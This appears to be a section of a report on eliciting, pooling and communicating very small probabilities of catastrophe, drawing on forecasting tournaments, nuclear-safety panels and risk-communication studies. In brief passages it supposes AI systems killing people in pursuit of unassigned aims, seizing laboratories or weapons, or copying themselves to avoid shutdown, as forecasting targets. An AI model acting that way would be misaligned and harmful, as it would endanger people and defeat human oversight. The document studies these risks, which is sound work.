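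Organisers could show experts each answer in two units. An expert who types 0.02% would immediately see "1 in 5,000" beside it and be asked whether both look right. This should catch misplaced zeros, but the first unit may still determine the answer, so organisers should vary which comes first. Evidence on the choice of unit comes mostly from larger probabilities. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a test in which 36 students forecast events such as the pound falling below a dollar within two months. Twenty-nine of them were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Wright and colleagues recommend letting experts answer in the form they prefer.

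Words can help too, but they mean different things in different professions. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) reports that two cancer specialists struggled to picture a hundred patients with a rare combination of symptoms and disliked comparing medical outcomes with lotteries. They were much more comfortable with a scale that had both words and numbers, and gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour with it. However, "improbable" stood at about 15% on the scale, while the doctors took it to mean 5% or less, because oncologists rarely tell patients that anything is impossible. The scale was quick and pleasant to use, but the study doesn't show that it made the answers more accurate.

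*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes giving experts a probability and asking for the outcome that goes with it. An interviewer would ask what death toll from an AI-enabled cyberattack has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, instead of asking how likely such an attack is to kill 10,000 people. The expert doesn't choose from a list of tiny probabilities, so the list can't bias the answer, but the expert still has to understand what 1 in 1,000 means.

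An interviewer can check an expert's estimate for one risk against their estimate for a total that includes it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% and the risk from all causes at 0.5% has made a mistake, and the interviewer can point it out immediately. Pinsent suggests also asking about estimates that are consistent. If someone gives 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics, the interviewer could say that natural pandemics then make up 80% of the total and ask whether they meant that. Karger and colleagues recommend such checks particularly for probabilities close to zero, where forecasts are erratic and there are few results to learn from.

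Consistent answers can still be wrong. In two studies by Wright and colleagues, people whose probabilities were more consistent were no better calibrated. One of the studies also found that calculating the probability of a combined event from its parts gave no better calibration than judging it directly. Correcting an inconsistency can also introduce bias. If the parts add up to more than the whole, the expert can raise the whole or lower the parts, and an interviewer who always suggests raising the whole will push every estimate up. It is better to ask which number the expert has better reasons for.

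If an expert answers zero, the interviewer should ask whether the event is impossible by definition or just too unlikely to put a number on. In the second case, the interviewer can ask whether the probability is below one in a million, then below one in a billion, and record "below one in a million" if the expert can't go further. Insisting on an exact figure would produce a number that the expert doesn't believe. Karger and colleagues would also discourage careless zeros by using the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for a wrong zero, but that penalty is only a real deterrent on questions that will be resolved.

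### The micro-probability programme

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test such techniques after the XPT. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe two tests for top forecasters, who would have a strong incentive to do well. One would check whether their judgements of "micro-probabilities" contradict one another. The other would ask for probabilities in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the right answer. They can run a simulation a million times to find out whether an event's true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, without waiting centuries.

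Part of the motivation was that some people argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should take the precaution of treating a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%. Pinsent objected that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way round, which would make the smaller number fairly trustworthy when someone gives it. But the people who gave extreme odds in the 1977 experiment were badly overconfident, so Pinsent's view needs testing too.

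Pavel Atanasov's experiment, mentioned earlier, is part of this programme. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that some methods looked more accurate than others, but the institute does not appear to have published the results, so there is no basis yet for recommending one method over the others.

Even a method of asking that clearly performs best in simulations might not work as well for AI. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise on simulations of climate, pandemics and nuclear deterrence, but they acknowledge that a century of research shows that training in one subject rarely carries over to another.

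### An interview from start to finish

The following interview is invented. The expert is an engineer who thinks that AI will keep improving but that it is very unlikely to kill people on a large scale.

The interviewer first defines the event: between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, AI systems pursuing aims that nobody gave them kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The engineer asks whether a military system that goes beyond its orders would count. They agree that it would if the deaths would not have happened had the system followed its orders, and that people deliberately using AI to kill would not count. The interviewer writes down both decisions because either could change the answer by a factor of ten.

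Next the engineer estimates the chances of ordinary events with known rates, to get used to small numbers. The interviewer then asks how the catastrophe could happen and what would prevent it, before asking for its probability. The engineer can imagine AI systems gaining control of laboratories or weapons, but thinks that ten years is a short time and that people would notice and shut the systems down.

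The engineer first answers zero but, when asked, says the event is not truly impossible. The engineer judges its chance to be below 1% and lower than that of ten heads in a row, but higher than that of twenty. (If an expert thought the chance was above 1%, the interviewer would ask about 3%, 10% and 30% instead of these smaller numbers.) The engineer narrows the answer to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, then chooses 1 in 30,000. The interviewer shows this as 0.003% and as about fifteen heads in a row, and the engineer is happy with all three versions.

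The interviewer now asks the engineer to estimate the same probability in steps. The engineer gives a 5% chance that systems capable of killing on this scale exist in time, a 10% chance that one of them then turns against people, and a 2% chance that nobody stops it before a tenth of humanity is dead. These multiply to 1 in 10,000, three times the direct answer. The engineer thinks the 2% was a bit high and the direct answer was a bit low, and settles on 1 in 20,000.

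So far the estimate assumes that the engineer is right about how easily people can control AI. The interviewer asks how likely it is that this view is badly wrong, and what the risk would be if so. The engineer says 5% and 1 in 200. The combined estimate is 0.95 × 1/20,000 + 0.05 × 1/200, or about 1 in 3,400. The second term is 84% of the total, so evidence about whether people can control AI would change the estimate far more than calculating the three steps more carefully.

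Before the AI questions, the engineer had put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity in that decade, from any cause, at 1 in 2,000. The interviewer points out that the engineer's AI estimate is about 60% of that total. The engineer thinks nuclear war and pandemics are much more likely than an AI catastrophe, and has better reasons for the AI estimate than for the total, so the engineer raises the total to 1 in 200. This reduces AI's share to 6%.

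To get a range, the interviewer asks how far the estimate could move if the engineer spent a year studying the question. It could fall to 1 in 100,000 if safeguards proved strong, or rise to 1 in 200 if the engineer's view of control proved wrong. The written record gives 1 in 3,400 with that range and the reasons for each end. A separate line gives the range the engineer thinks informed colleagues could defend, from one in a million to 10%.

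The engineer then reads the other experts' reasons and answers again in private. If the engineer gives a different number, the interviewer asks whether that is because of a new argument or only because others disagreed. Anyone who later averages the panel's answers needs to know this, because an expert who has moved towards the group is no longer giving a fully independent opinion.

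## How should differing estimates be combined?

Somebody usually has to combine a panel's estimates into a single number. When the estimates are very small, the choice of formula can change that number by a factor of ten or more.

### Four rules and seven forecasts

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities suits a reader who thinks one of the respondents is right but has no idea which. The median depends on how many answers are above or below it but not on how far away they are, so a reader who uses it is assuming that those distances contain no useful information.

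The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

One way to combine estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds, then divide that mean by one plus itself to get a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds, so for small probabilities every factor of ten counts equally. The method assumes that people are about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A trimmed version first drops the highest and lowest answers, on the assumption that they are the most likely to be mistakes.

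In October 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. Their answers were 1%, 0.1251%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.056%, 0.0144% and 0.000001% (1 in 100 million). The table shows the combined estimate each rule gives for these answers, and for the same answers with one changed.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean, trimmed |
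|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.020% | 0.066% |
| Lowest raised to 1 in 10,000 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.074% | 0.066% |
| Lowest changed to exactly zero | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0 | 0.066% |
| Highest raised to 50% | 7.2% | 0.10% | 0.038% | 0.066% |

The same seven people can therefore appear to put the risk at 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. The highest answer accounts for 70% of the mean, which barely changes whether the lowest is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. The untrimmed geometric mean is much less sensitive to a high answer, but one very low answer can lower it a lot.

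Samotsvety published the trimmed figure. In an earlier post, Samotsvety (2022) explained that it trimmed its forecasts because the outliers were so extreme. But extreme respondents can still affect a trimmed result. If the person who said 1 in 100 million had not taken part, the rule would have dropped the 0.0144% answer instead, and the result would have been 0.096%. Samotsvety acknowledged that with so few forecasters, the results were fairly sensitive to each one.

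The group also estimated the London risk in three steps, from a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine to a wider nuclear conflict to a strike on London. Multiplying the pooled answers gave 0.02%, less than a third of the direct estimate, even though the steps allowed up to three months and the direct question only one. Nuño Sempere, one of the forecasters, thought a threefold gap was fairly normal for events with probabilities below 1%. The highest estimate from the different pooling rules was ten times the lowest.

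A zero causes the most trouble for the geometric mean, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. Leaving out the zero gives 0.10% for the other six London forecasts. Replacing it with one in a million gives 0.038%, and with one in a trillion gives 0.0053%. The analyst's choice of replacement can therefore affect the result more than any one forecaster's opinion.

### The spread in the 2022 tournament

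Forecasts about AI differ much more than those of the seven London forecasters. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 XPT forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 into yearly risks. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, had answered exactly zero. Grilo suspects they meant "astronomically low" and left them out. Among the rest, the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th. Over the whole period, that is roughly the difference between a 37% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance.

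| Rule | Yearly risk of AI extinction | As 1-in-X |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 1 in 830 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1 in 7,800 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 1 in 18,000 |

The mean is 22 times the geometric mean. Grilo points out that this gap is small next to the disagreement between forecasters, so siding with the optimists or the pessimists matters much more than which rule one picks. But readers who see only the pooled figure can't choose between the forecasters, so the choice of rule matters a great deal to them. The treatment of the zeros also matters a great deal. If Grilo had replaced all seven with a yearly risk of one in a trillion, the geometric mean would have fallen by about half.

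### The case for averaging log-odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds argue that a very low estimate may contain real knowledge, which the plain mean throws away. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of an event at 10%, while an insider with better information says 1 in 1,000. The mean is 5.05%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000 instead, the mean would barely change, to 5.005%, but the estimate from the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

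Taking the geometric mean of the odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both people agree that a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the event by ten. Each person's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean, so they get the same result whether they pool their estimates before or after updating. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The plain mean of the probabilities lacks it. If the estimates are 10% and 0.1%, pooling first gives 35%, while updating first gives 27%.

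The geometric mean of odds has also done well in practice. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions on world politics, and found that it had lower (better) Brier scores than the mean or the median. A later comparison used about 850 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. The three ranked in the same order on the logarithmic score.

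These results provide little evidence about how to combine very small probabilities. Metaculus did not accept probabilities below 1%, as Samotsvety noted, and the Brier score barely differs between forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Even on ordinary questions, the choice of rule was not the most important factor. In the Metaculus comparison, the arithmetic mean with more weight on recent forecasts beat the geometric mean of odds without that weighting.

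### Rival models and expected losses

The argument from insider knowledge fails when the low number comes from a mistaken model instead of better information. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. One expert puts the chance of the disaster at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean implies an expected loss of about $5 billion and the geometric mean of odds about $1.04 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying under either rule. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the mean still implies a loss of about $5 billion, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1 in 95,000, which implies a loss of about $1 million, far less than the safeguard costs. Under the geometric mean of odds, one person with a low enough estimate can make any precaution appear not worth buying, even if everyone else thinks the disaster is likely.

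If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the first expert is right, the probability of disaster is at least 5%, half the first expert's estimate, however low the second expert's estimate is. The same arithmetic gave the minimum probability of disaster when a safety argument might be flawed, and settled the dispute about which average to use in Bates's model of AI risk.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* applies this reasoning to a reader who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. The better method depends on how the experts reached their answers. If each has committed to a single theory, the reader is choosing between theories and should average the probabilities. But if each has already weighed every theory and the other's evidence, their numbers are more like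 two noisy measurements of the same quantity, and the case for averaging log odds is stronger.

The plain mean of the estimates isn't always right for a decision. Suppose experts put the yearly chance that an institution will close at 10% and 0.1%. Under the first estimate it would last 10 years on average, and under the second 1,000. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should expect 505 years. But the mean of the yearly risks is 5.05%, which implies only about 20 years. Working out the result under each estimate and then averaging the results is safer.

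The same problem affects risks "by 2100". If one person puts the chance of extinction over 78 years at 50% and another puts it at zero, the mean is 25%. Converting both answers to yearly rates, averaging them and converting back gives 29%.

### Pushing a pooled forecast towards the extremes

Every rule so far gives a number between the lowest and highest answers, but the right number can lie outside that range. Suppose someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. Two players look only at their own cards, and each says there is a 50% chance that the third player will win. A player holding the king would have said zero, so the third player must have it, and the correct combined estimate is 100%.

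Forecasters often hold separate pieces of evidence. If each has a different reason to think an event unlikely, someone who knew all the reasons would think it less likely than any of them did. Tournament organisers have therefore "extremised" pooled forecasts by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In one mathematical model of how forecasters share information, the power that performs best in the worst case is about 1.73. In the Metaculus comparison, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds but made its logarithmic score worse.

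Powers like these greatly reduce very small probabilities. Raising the odds for the superforecasters' 0.38% to the power of 1.73 gives about 1 in 15,000, and a power of 2.5 gives about 1 in 1.1 million. Neither reduction would be based on new evidence from the respondents.

Extremising also suits these forecasts poorly because XPT participants spent months reading one another's reasons and so shared much of their evidence. It corrects for underconfidence, but people who give extreme odds have usually been overconfident. Its past success may not last. The Metaculus community seems to have been underconfident in its early years and better calibrated later, which would remove most of the benefit of extremising.

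A more fundamental problem is that extremising can push a forecast in the wrong direction. Raising odds to a power moves a forecast away from 50%, as if everyone had started from even odds. A more careful version moves it away from a baseline, the probability people would give before considering their own evidence. Suppose the baseline is one in a million and forecasters with separate evidence give a pooled estimate of 1 in 1,000. Their evidence has raised the probability, so combining it should raise the estimate further. With a power of 1.73, the more careful version gives 13%, whereas starting from even odds gives 1 in 155,000. Nobody knows the right baseline for AI catastrophe, so it is better not to extremise these forecasts.

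### Twelve experts on broken pipes

Regulators have had to choose between means in a case where much depended on the choice. Reactor designers have to plan for a break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. The NRC was considering whether to base some requirements on a smaller break, so it needed to know how often breaks of each size occur. It published its estimates in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008).

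The twelve experts came from industry, consultancies, national laboratories and foreign safety bodies. Some of them first calculated how often pipes would break under a few well-defined conditions. In day-long interviews, each expert then estimated how much more or less often other parts would fail, giving a middle value and a 90% range. Most people find it easier to say that one weld is five times as likely to fail as another than to estimate a failure rate of one in a million without a reference point.

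The study pooled the experts' answers with geometric means. For one common reactor type, it estimated the average frequency of the smallest breaks at about 1 in 140 per year and that of the largest at about 1 in 34 million per year. Plants have had enough small leaks to check the first estimate, which was about twice the rate in the operating record. For the other main type of American reactor, the small-break estimate was within 20% of the recorded rate. Nobody can check the estimates for the largest breaks, where the experts also disagreed most. The confidence bounds on the panel's estimates spanned up to a factor of 1,000.

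The analysts tested how much the results depended on their other choices, such as how to correct for overconfident experts. The pooling rule affected the results most. Using arithmetic means, or mixing the experts' full distributions with equal weight, gave significantly higher averages and upper limits. The NRC therefore declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose and considered the results of all the methods when choosing the new break size.

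At a public meeting, NRC staff said the study used the geometric mean so that one panel member with an exceedingly high or low value would not dominate. The geometric mean works well against high values. If eleven experts agree and the twelfth gives a frequency 10,000 times theirs, the arithmetic mean rises more than 800-fold and the geometric mean only 2.2-fold. But if the twelfth answer is 10,000 times lower, the arithmetic mean falls by only 8%, while the geometric mean falls by more than half. For a regulator, the less obvious danger is a confident expert whose estimate is far too low. The NRC still started from the geometric mean of the panel's results when it updated its pipe-break figures with operating data up to mid-2024.

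The choice of average could have mattered at Yucca Mountain too. The ten volcano experts' combined figure of 15 in a billion per year was a plain average of their means. The geometric mean would have been 10.7 in a billion, barely above the legal threshold of 10.

### Weighting experts by test questions

All these rules treat the experts as equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that tests them first. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer about ten questions from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they usually give a middle value and a 90% range.

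The method scores each expert in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures how likely the expert's results would be if the ranges were right. For example, if seven of ten true values fall outside someone's 90% ranges, the chance of doing that badly by luck is about 1 in 110,000. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight.

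Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the method since 2006. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of them, but the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Colson and Cooke then repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. In this fairer test, performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

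Most of the improvement came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted ranges were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had somewhat lower statistical accuracy. That trade-off is worthwhile for many engineering questions, but less clearly so when the main fear is overlooking an unlikely disaster.

Testing experts reveals large differences between them. *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke also give evidence against averaging the experts' percentiles. Like the geometric mean, this method concentrates on the values where experts agree, and in 18 of the 33 studies its ranges failed the usual statistical test of accuracy.

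Cooke's method would be hard to use on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of quantities, such as a length or a price, and that testing how well people judge probabilities takes many more questions. They instead tried weighting people by signs of good judgement, including the quality of their reasoning and willingness to change their minds. Most of these methods beat the simple average and the median, but the scores were very similar.

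An organiser could still ask AI experts for ranges on quantities that will soon be known, such as benchmark scores or spending on computer chips, and give less weight to those who do badly. This would identify careless respondents, but it probably wouldn't change the pooled risk estimate much, because accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-range risk.

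### Averaging two camps

Pooling makes most sense when estimates cluster around a common view, but the estimates of people who have thought hard about AI risk often don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks, they read, debated in writing and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

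Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

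The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. Misunderstanding and differing forecasts of AI progress do not explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well and both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%. The median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

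The mean of the two final medians is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%. Neither describes what a typical participant in either group believed. The median of all 22 answers would be no better, because replacing one or two people could move it from one group's estimates to the other's. The organisers also recruited participants because they disagreed, so an average of their answers reflects the recruitment as much as expert opinion.

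A reader who has to act on a single probability can still use both figures. The two camps had seen the same evidence but interpreted it through different worldviews, so they are more like rival models than like forecasters who each have different information. That favours a weighted arithmetic mean, with weights the reader chooses openly. Someone who thinks the sceptics are 90% likely to be right gets 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. To get a figure below 0.5%, they would have to give the concerned camp less than a 2% chance of being right.

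New evidence can change those weights, but probably not quickly. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

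## How should a very small probability be shown to decision-makers?

The wording of a panel's pooled estimate affects how large the risk seems to decision-makers, such as a minister or a company's board, just as the form of a question affects the number people give. Most experiments on how wording affects perceived risk used medical risks of 0.1% or more, so applying their results to a risk of one in a million requires some extrapolation.

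### Percentages, 1-in-X and fixed denominators

Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, surveyed 5,520 people in the UK about how to tell someone their chance of dying if they caught the virus. In one experiment, people saw five risks, the smallest 0.1%, and rated each on a slider from very low to very high. They rated the risks lowest when these were shown as percentages. Ratings were 11 percentage points higher on the slider for "x in 100", 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x".

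Part of this gap came from contrast with the other risks people saw. The "x in 100" and "1 in x" groups were both shown a 1% risk as "1 in 100", but rated it very differently. The two groups' ratings did not differ among people who saw that risk first. The gap between formats may also shrink at 0.1%, so "1 in a million" won't necessarily seem much larger than "0.0001%".

*Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* reports the same bias outside medicine and suggests that the "1" makes people picture a single person. If so, the effect may be weaker for probabilities of human extinction, where the "1" stands for one possible future.

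Freeman and colleagues also ran their test in reverse, describing people and asking for each one's chance of dying. Those who answered in percentages gave higher chances than those who answered with a number of people in 100 or 1,000. One percentage point seems smaller to people than one person, so they use more percentage points to express the same worry. This supports the idea that the 1-in-X question in the XPT survey drew low answers partly because the format makes risks look large, though the effect is far too small to explain most of the fall.

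More seriously, the 1-in-X format can mislead readers when they compare risks. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) warns that some readers will take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A fixed denominator avoids this by giving the larger risk the larger number. For example, 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 2,500 become 3 in 100,000 and 40 in 100,000.

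No single denominator works well for the full range of AI estimates. The AI experts' 3% is 3,000 out of 100,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 380, but 1 in 30 million is 0.003. A denominator of a billion turns the three estimates into 30 million, 3.8 million and 33, which avoids decimals, but readers then have to picture a billion of something.

Freeman and colleagues recommend showing a risk mainly as a percentage, with a frequency out of 10,000 added, because readers agreed most about how large the percentages were. But their results suggest giving the frequency more prominence when the risk is very small. People who saw a risk of 2% or 20% had more than three times the odds of reporting the percentage correctly as people who saw 0.01%. The size of the risk made no such difference when people were asked how many of 10,000 people would die.

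Evidence from weather forecasting is less favourable to frequencies. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes an experiment in which people understood forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies. But the public website that grew out of this research left a blank wherever the chance of bad weather was below 5%, so it offers little guidance on small probabilities.

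### How much context readers need

Even a reader who understands the format may not react to the number. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, gave people information about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that these people would pay the same average insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Premiums also hardly differed between 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

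Each participant saw only one of these risks, and each looks small on its own. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" to tell low probabilities apart. In particular, people need comparison situations at different points on the probability scale so they can draw on their own feelings about risk.

Showing two probabilities side by side helps, but readers can know which is larger and still give the difference too little weight. In another study that Sunstein describes, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is three times as large. It may therefore help to show the expected deaths as well, which are 80,000 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction and 8,000 for a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

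Sunstein also reports that people tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". Below some threshold they pay little or nothing for insurance, and above it they pay far more than the expected loss. An individual can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed. An official who applies an individual's threshold to a whole population will therefore ignore risks that harm many people.

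The period over which a probability is stated also affects how seriously people take it. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) reports that managers take an earthquake more seriously when told its chance is 1 in 4 over a factory's 25-year life than when told it is 1 in 100 a year. People are also more willing to wear seat belts when told the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 3 over 50 years of driving than when told it is 1 in 100,000 per trip. The two accident figures agree for someone who makes about 40,000 trips in those 50 years, or a little over two a day.

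A writer can make almost any risk look larger by stating it over a longer period. The fairest choice is the period that the decision covers, such as the year in which a company plans to offer a model. For longer plans, readers need estimates for several dates, because forecasters don't expect the yearly risk from AI to stay constant.

### Logarithmic scales and units of risk

A risk ladder is a vertical scale with several risks marked on it. If 3% were one metre above zero on a linear ladder, 1 in 30 million would be about a thousandth of a millimetre above zero. On a logarithmic ladder with one rung for each factor of ten, both would be easy to see, about six rungs apart.

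It is unclear whether readers understand logarithmic ladders. Freeman and colleagues expected a 12% risk to look larger on a logarithmic ladder, where it sits higher up than on an ordinary one, but found no significant difference in how large or worrying it seemed. They write that readers trusted the ordinary ladder more, but the difference was small (4.2 against 4.0 out of 7) and narrowly missed statistical significance. They could not make the same comparison for a 0.1% risk because some participants had seen a faulty graphic. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 charts in which people understood ordinary scales better than logarithmic ones. Since AI estimates won't fit on an ordinary scale, a logarithmic ladder should at least have "ten times as likely" printed between its rungs.

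*The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) proposed putting small probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where an event with probability p scores −log₁₀(p). A certain event scores 0, having a birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. For small probabilities, the score is almost exactly the base-10 log-odds with the sign reversed.

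These scores are easy to remember, but a higher score means a smaller risk, as with 1-in-X. The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would score 1.5 and 2.4, which looks like a small difference even though one probability is eight times the other. Ritchie points out that adding the scores of independent events gives the score for all of them happening. Being struck by lightning on one's birthday, for example, scores 8.0. Readers who added the scores for the steps towards an AI catastrophe would get the wrong result, because those steps are not independent. Ritchie did not test the scale on readers.

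A micromort is a one in a million chance of dying, so a bigger number means a bigger risk. The superforecasters' estimate comes to 3,800 micromorts per person by 2100, or an average of about 49 a year, compared with about 250 a year from car accidents in the United States in the 1970s. Micromorts are convenient for comparing dangers to one person, but measuring extinction this way counts it as eight billion separate deaths and leaves out the loss of everyone who might have lived later.

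### Comparisons with other risks

Schneider and colleagues found the phrase "struck by lightning" in 136 British newspaper articles that mentioned COVID-19 vaccines. They suspect that writers used it to make the risk of side effects seem acceptable. But people's acceptance of a risk depends on more than its probability, so the comparison can look like an attempt to persuade. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s summary made a similar comparison between reactor accidents and meteors.

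People interviewed by Freeman and colleagues rejected comparisons between COVID-19 and most other causes of death. They found it more useful to see how the risk from COVID-19 varied with age and health. For AI, the equivalent would be to show the same panel's estimates for other dates, for other catastrophes with the same death toll, or with and without a particular safeguard.

A comparison with the normal level of risk can matter as much as the probability itself. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, the public heard only that the chance of a major earthquake was low. Schneider and colleagues point out that it was also 100 to 1,000 times higher than usual for the region. If a new AI model raised the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a report could truthfully call the risk low, but a government would also want to know that it had risen a hundredfold.

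Reports that divide a risk by cause should also give the total probability. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* finds that an outcome seems less likely when people read a list of the ways it could happen, each with its own probability. For example, someone who reads 0.5% for loss of control, 0.3% for pathogens and 0.2% for cyberattacks may not realise that the total is about 1%. At least part of the effect comes from a small share of readers who give very low answers, and helping people understand the figures reduces it.

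### An asteroid whose number kept changing

In late January 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. The asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. This put it at level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the energy it would release. By 18 February the estimate had risen to 3.1%, the highest on record for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week it had fallen to about 0.004%, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

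The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth often rises before it drops sharply, so someone who followed the headlines could easily have concluded that the astronomers had made a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, is somewhere on that line. If every crossing point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line is short enough to exclude Earth, the chance is zero.

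A calibrated estimate of 1% can have nearly a one in three chance of reaching 3.1% before the answer is known, so a rise of this size doesn't mean the estimate was wrong or that further rises are likely. The Torino scale conveyed this fairly well. The level stayed at 3 while the percentage tripled, and the official description of level 3 states that new observations will most likely bring an asteroid back to level 0.

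Reports on AI risk could also state in advance what would change their estimates. There is no guarantee that the uncertainty will be resolved soon, because no planned observation would settle the question as telescope observations did for the asteroid 2024 YR4.

### What "remote" means

Organisations that prefer words to numbers often publish official meanings for them:

| Term | Where it is used | Official meaning |
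|---|---|---|
| Remote | US intelligence | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | US intelligence | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | UN climate panel (IPCC) | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | UN climate panel (IPCC) | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | UN climate panel (IPCC) | 0–33% |

"Very unlikely" has two meanings in the table. The terms are also too coarse for the smallest estimates of AI risk. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

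Readers don't reliably use the official meanings of probability terms. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 intelligence officers what probabilities they attached to the terms in their own reports, and their answers varied. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely*, asked 250 speakers of five languages to colour squares in a grid of 100 to match such terms. Several translations conveyed a clearly higher or lower probability than the English original. People chose similar words for chances above 80% but varied more for middling and low ones. An international agreement that calls a risk "highly unlikely" may therefore mean different things to the countries that sign it.

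Adding numbers to probability words helps if each number appears next to the word. Schneider and colleagues describe an international study of the IPCC's probability terms, in which readers interpreted statements more accurately when the number accompanied the word every time than when the terms were defined in a separate table.

### "Very low" in AI developers' reports

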